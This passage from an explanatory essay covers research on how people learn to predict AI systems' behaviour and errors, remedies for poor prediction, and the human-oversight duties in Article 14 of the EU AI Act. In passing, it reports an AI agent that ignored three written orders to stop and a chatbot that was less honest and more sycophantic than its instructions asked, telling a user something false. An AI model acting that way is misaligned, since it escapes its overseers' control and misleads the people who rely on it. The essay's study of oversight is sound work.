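| Number of likes, severe toxicity, or writing quality | None |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | Available |
| Writing quality or its reverse, depending on the number of likes | Compact |
| Number of likes, with random noise added | Aligned |

About 50 people saw each algorithm's feed. They practised on some pairs of posts, learning each time whether they were right, and then took a test without feedback. Guessing would have given 50%. Participants averaged 85% on algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the rest. They scored 79.6% on the hardest algorithm that met all three conditions and 61.6% on the easiest one that did not.

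Participants also explained what they thought the algorithm was doing. Those who described it exactly predicted 97.5% of its choices, and those who were completely wrong predicted 55%. So people had little trouble applying the right concept once they found it, but finding it was hard. Of those who saw an algorithm that met all the conditions, 61% described it exactly or nearly so, compared with less than 1% of the others.

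People mostly looked for concepts they already associated with social media. When an algorithm did not use likes, views or other signs of engagement, 44% of participants still believed that it did. Feedback did not always correct them. After a wrong prediction, more than 50 people added to their explanation of the algorithm and ended up with a vague mixture, such as views, dates and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden. A supervisor can make the same mistake by deciding that an AI agent has trouble with "long, complicated or unusual" tasks, since almost any failure will seem to confirm that description.

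The results support the theory well, but "only then" is too strong. One participant was right 87% of the time while believing that the algorithm put shorter posts first. It actually ranked posts by a ratio of likes, retweets and views, which happened to correlate with length in that set. Her success would probably have ended with a different set of posts, much as Yue's did with a different inbox.

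The first half of the claim is partly true by definition, because a person who has found the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does will predict its behaviour correctly. The more informative result is that people rarely find a concept that is unfamiliar or made of unrelated parts, even when the algorithm follows it perfectly.

The alignment condition describes when simulation would work, because a participant who substitutes her own judgment for the algorithm's will be right wherever the two agree. But to predict a ranking by toxicity, for example, she first had to work out from the feed that it was ranked by toxicity, which looks more like forming a theory. Most successful predictions in this experiment probably combined simulation and theory, except for rankings by likes or date, where participants only had to compare numbers.

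The experiment did not test algorithms that consistently apply a different definition of the same concept. The algorithms that failed only on alignment were noisy or not very accurate. An overseer's egocentric errors come from consistent differences, as when the parenting chatbot Dewey matches questions by a measure of similarity that no parent would use. Researchers could test this by asking participants to rate the toxicity of each post themselves and then predict the ratings of a model that consistently judges toxicity differently. If their predictions followed their own ratings even after feedback, they would be failing to correct for the difference.

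Popowski and colleagues say that their theory would need changes to cover how people predict errors, since people may have to know something about how a system works internally to see where it will fall short of its aim. The results from Marvin suggest that the same conditions might apply to the error boundary itself. Players learned where Marvin failed when the pattern was one simple rule, involved few features and held consistently. The toxicity ranking shows why predicting a system's errors still differs from predicting its behavior. People can predict most of the ranking algorithm's choices using their own judgment, but that judgment will mislead them where the algorithm misjudges a post.

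The participants also had to learn only one fixed algorithm, so the study did not examine how people adapt when an algorithm changes, as current AI models usually do.

### Which remedies improve prediction

Practice with feedback has the clearest measured effect. In the game with Marvin, it helped players go from making frequent mistakes to almost none when Marvin's errors all followed a simple rule, but it hardly helped when Marvin also made errors outside that rule. Practicing the task without feedback on predictions seems to be a poor substitute, based on the results of the students who landed spaceships.

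A company could offer this kind of practice by keeping a set of past tasks with known correct answers. Whenever it changed models, supervisors could predict which tasks the new model would fail and then see the results. The set could include many failures, because errors in ordinary work are too rare to learn from. Supervisors would then also need to know the real error rate, or they might trust the model too little.

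A quicker method is to tell people about failures that others have found. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular kinds of cases, including its common errors. In three experiments, these descriptions sometimes improved the joint performance of people and AI. The descriptions help less when people would have spotted the error anyway, or when people know the AI is wrong but cannot correct it. They had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. The experiments measured the quality of decisions, which matters in the end, but the improvement does not directly measure how well people predicted the AI.

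Another approach is to show people some of what happens inside the model. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on a small version of Llama. Before talking to it, participants predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and formality. Half then saw a chart of the traits the researchers had measured inside the model.

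To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers had the model answer the same questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. They averaged its internal activity in each case and subtracted one from the other. This gives a direction, b, in the space of possible activity. If a is the activity at the end of a participant's instructions, the chatbot's score for the trait is

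*score = (a · b) ÷ length of b,*

which measures how far a points in the direction of empathy. They then rescaled the scores so that the most extreme instructions they had generated for each trait scored 1.

Participants' predictions correlated with the scores for every trait the researchers could analyse, so they had some idea of what their instructions would do. But they misjudged the strength of 11 of 15 traits, mostly by expecting better behaviour than the scores indicated. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful and honest, and less sycophantic. One participant who had explicitly asked for honesty saw from the chart that the model was not prioritising it, and the chatbot then told her something false.

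People who expect a chatbot to be honest because its instructions ask for honesty are judging it as they would a cooperative person. But the study may exaggerate the error. Its 11 traits came from only eight scales, so someone who predicted too much honesty was often also counted as predicting too little sycophancy. A participant who rated her chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy may have meant only that it would be very kind, not that it would be almost as empathetic as the researchers' most extreme instructions could make it. The scores also come from the model's internal activity before it responds, and they measure some traits better than others. For making things up, the strength of the trait in the researchers' test instructions explained only 34% of the variation in the score, compared with up to 90% for other traits.

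The chart was popular, but there is no evidence that it improved people's predictions. People who had seen it were no more confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour, revised their instructions about as often as the others, and ended up with similar chatbots. Karny and colleagues did not ask for new predictions after showing people the chart, so they could have missed an improvement in accuracy. Those who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more at the end (5.60 versus 5.13 on a seven-point scale). But trust had risen by similar amounts in both groups, so the chart may not have caused the difference. If it did, there is no sign that it also made people better at judging when to trust the chatbot.

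Remedies from other studies have also had mixed results. In one experiment, describing an AI as a black box led some people to divide work better. GPT-4's explanations of its answers made people much more confident but barely more accurate. Nobody has compared all these methods on the same task, so their effects cannot be ranked precisely. The methods that worked best gave people information about where the system fails, which they would otherwise have to work out from a description of its mechanism or a chart of its character.

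### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union has made some of this understanding a legal matter. Article 14 of its AI Act (2024) deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

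- properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The evidence suggests that people can learn where a system fails if its errors follow a simple, consistent pattern and they get practice or someone tells them the pattern. An example might be a program that scores loan applications and fails mainly for people with very short credit histories. If a system's errors are partly random, or its developer updates it every few months, an overseer may know in general terms that it makes mistakes but be unable to predict where the next one will be.

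The study of the writing assistant gives developers no reason to think that explaining how a system works is enough to meet the requirement, though it is too small to show that such explanations do harm. It also suggests that knowing about errors is not enough, since most participants knew that some suggestions were faulty and many letters still contained mistakes. Output that includes reasoning text is also difficult to interpret, because readers are poor at telling which parts of that text affected the rest.

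The last two items depend less on what people can predict. A developer can build a reliable stop button whether or not the overseer understands the system, and Yue would have benefited from one when her agent ignored three written orders to stop. But a button helps only if the overseer realises in time that she should press it. Students in the spaceship experiment had to judge whether a landing was about to fail, and they recognised only a little over half of the AI's failures.

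Article 14 does not say how to check that an overseer has understood a system's limits. A company could test this directly by giving her 50 cases the system has already handled, without the results, and asking her which ones the system got wrong. Her score would show whether she knows where the current version fails, and the company could repeat the test after each update.
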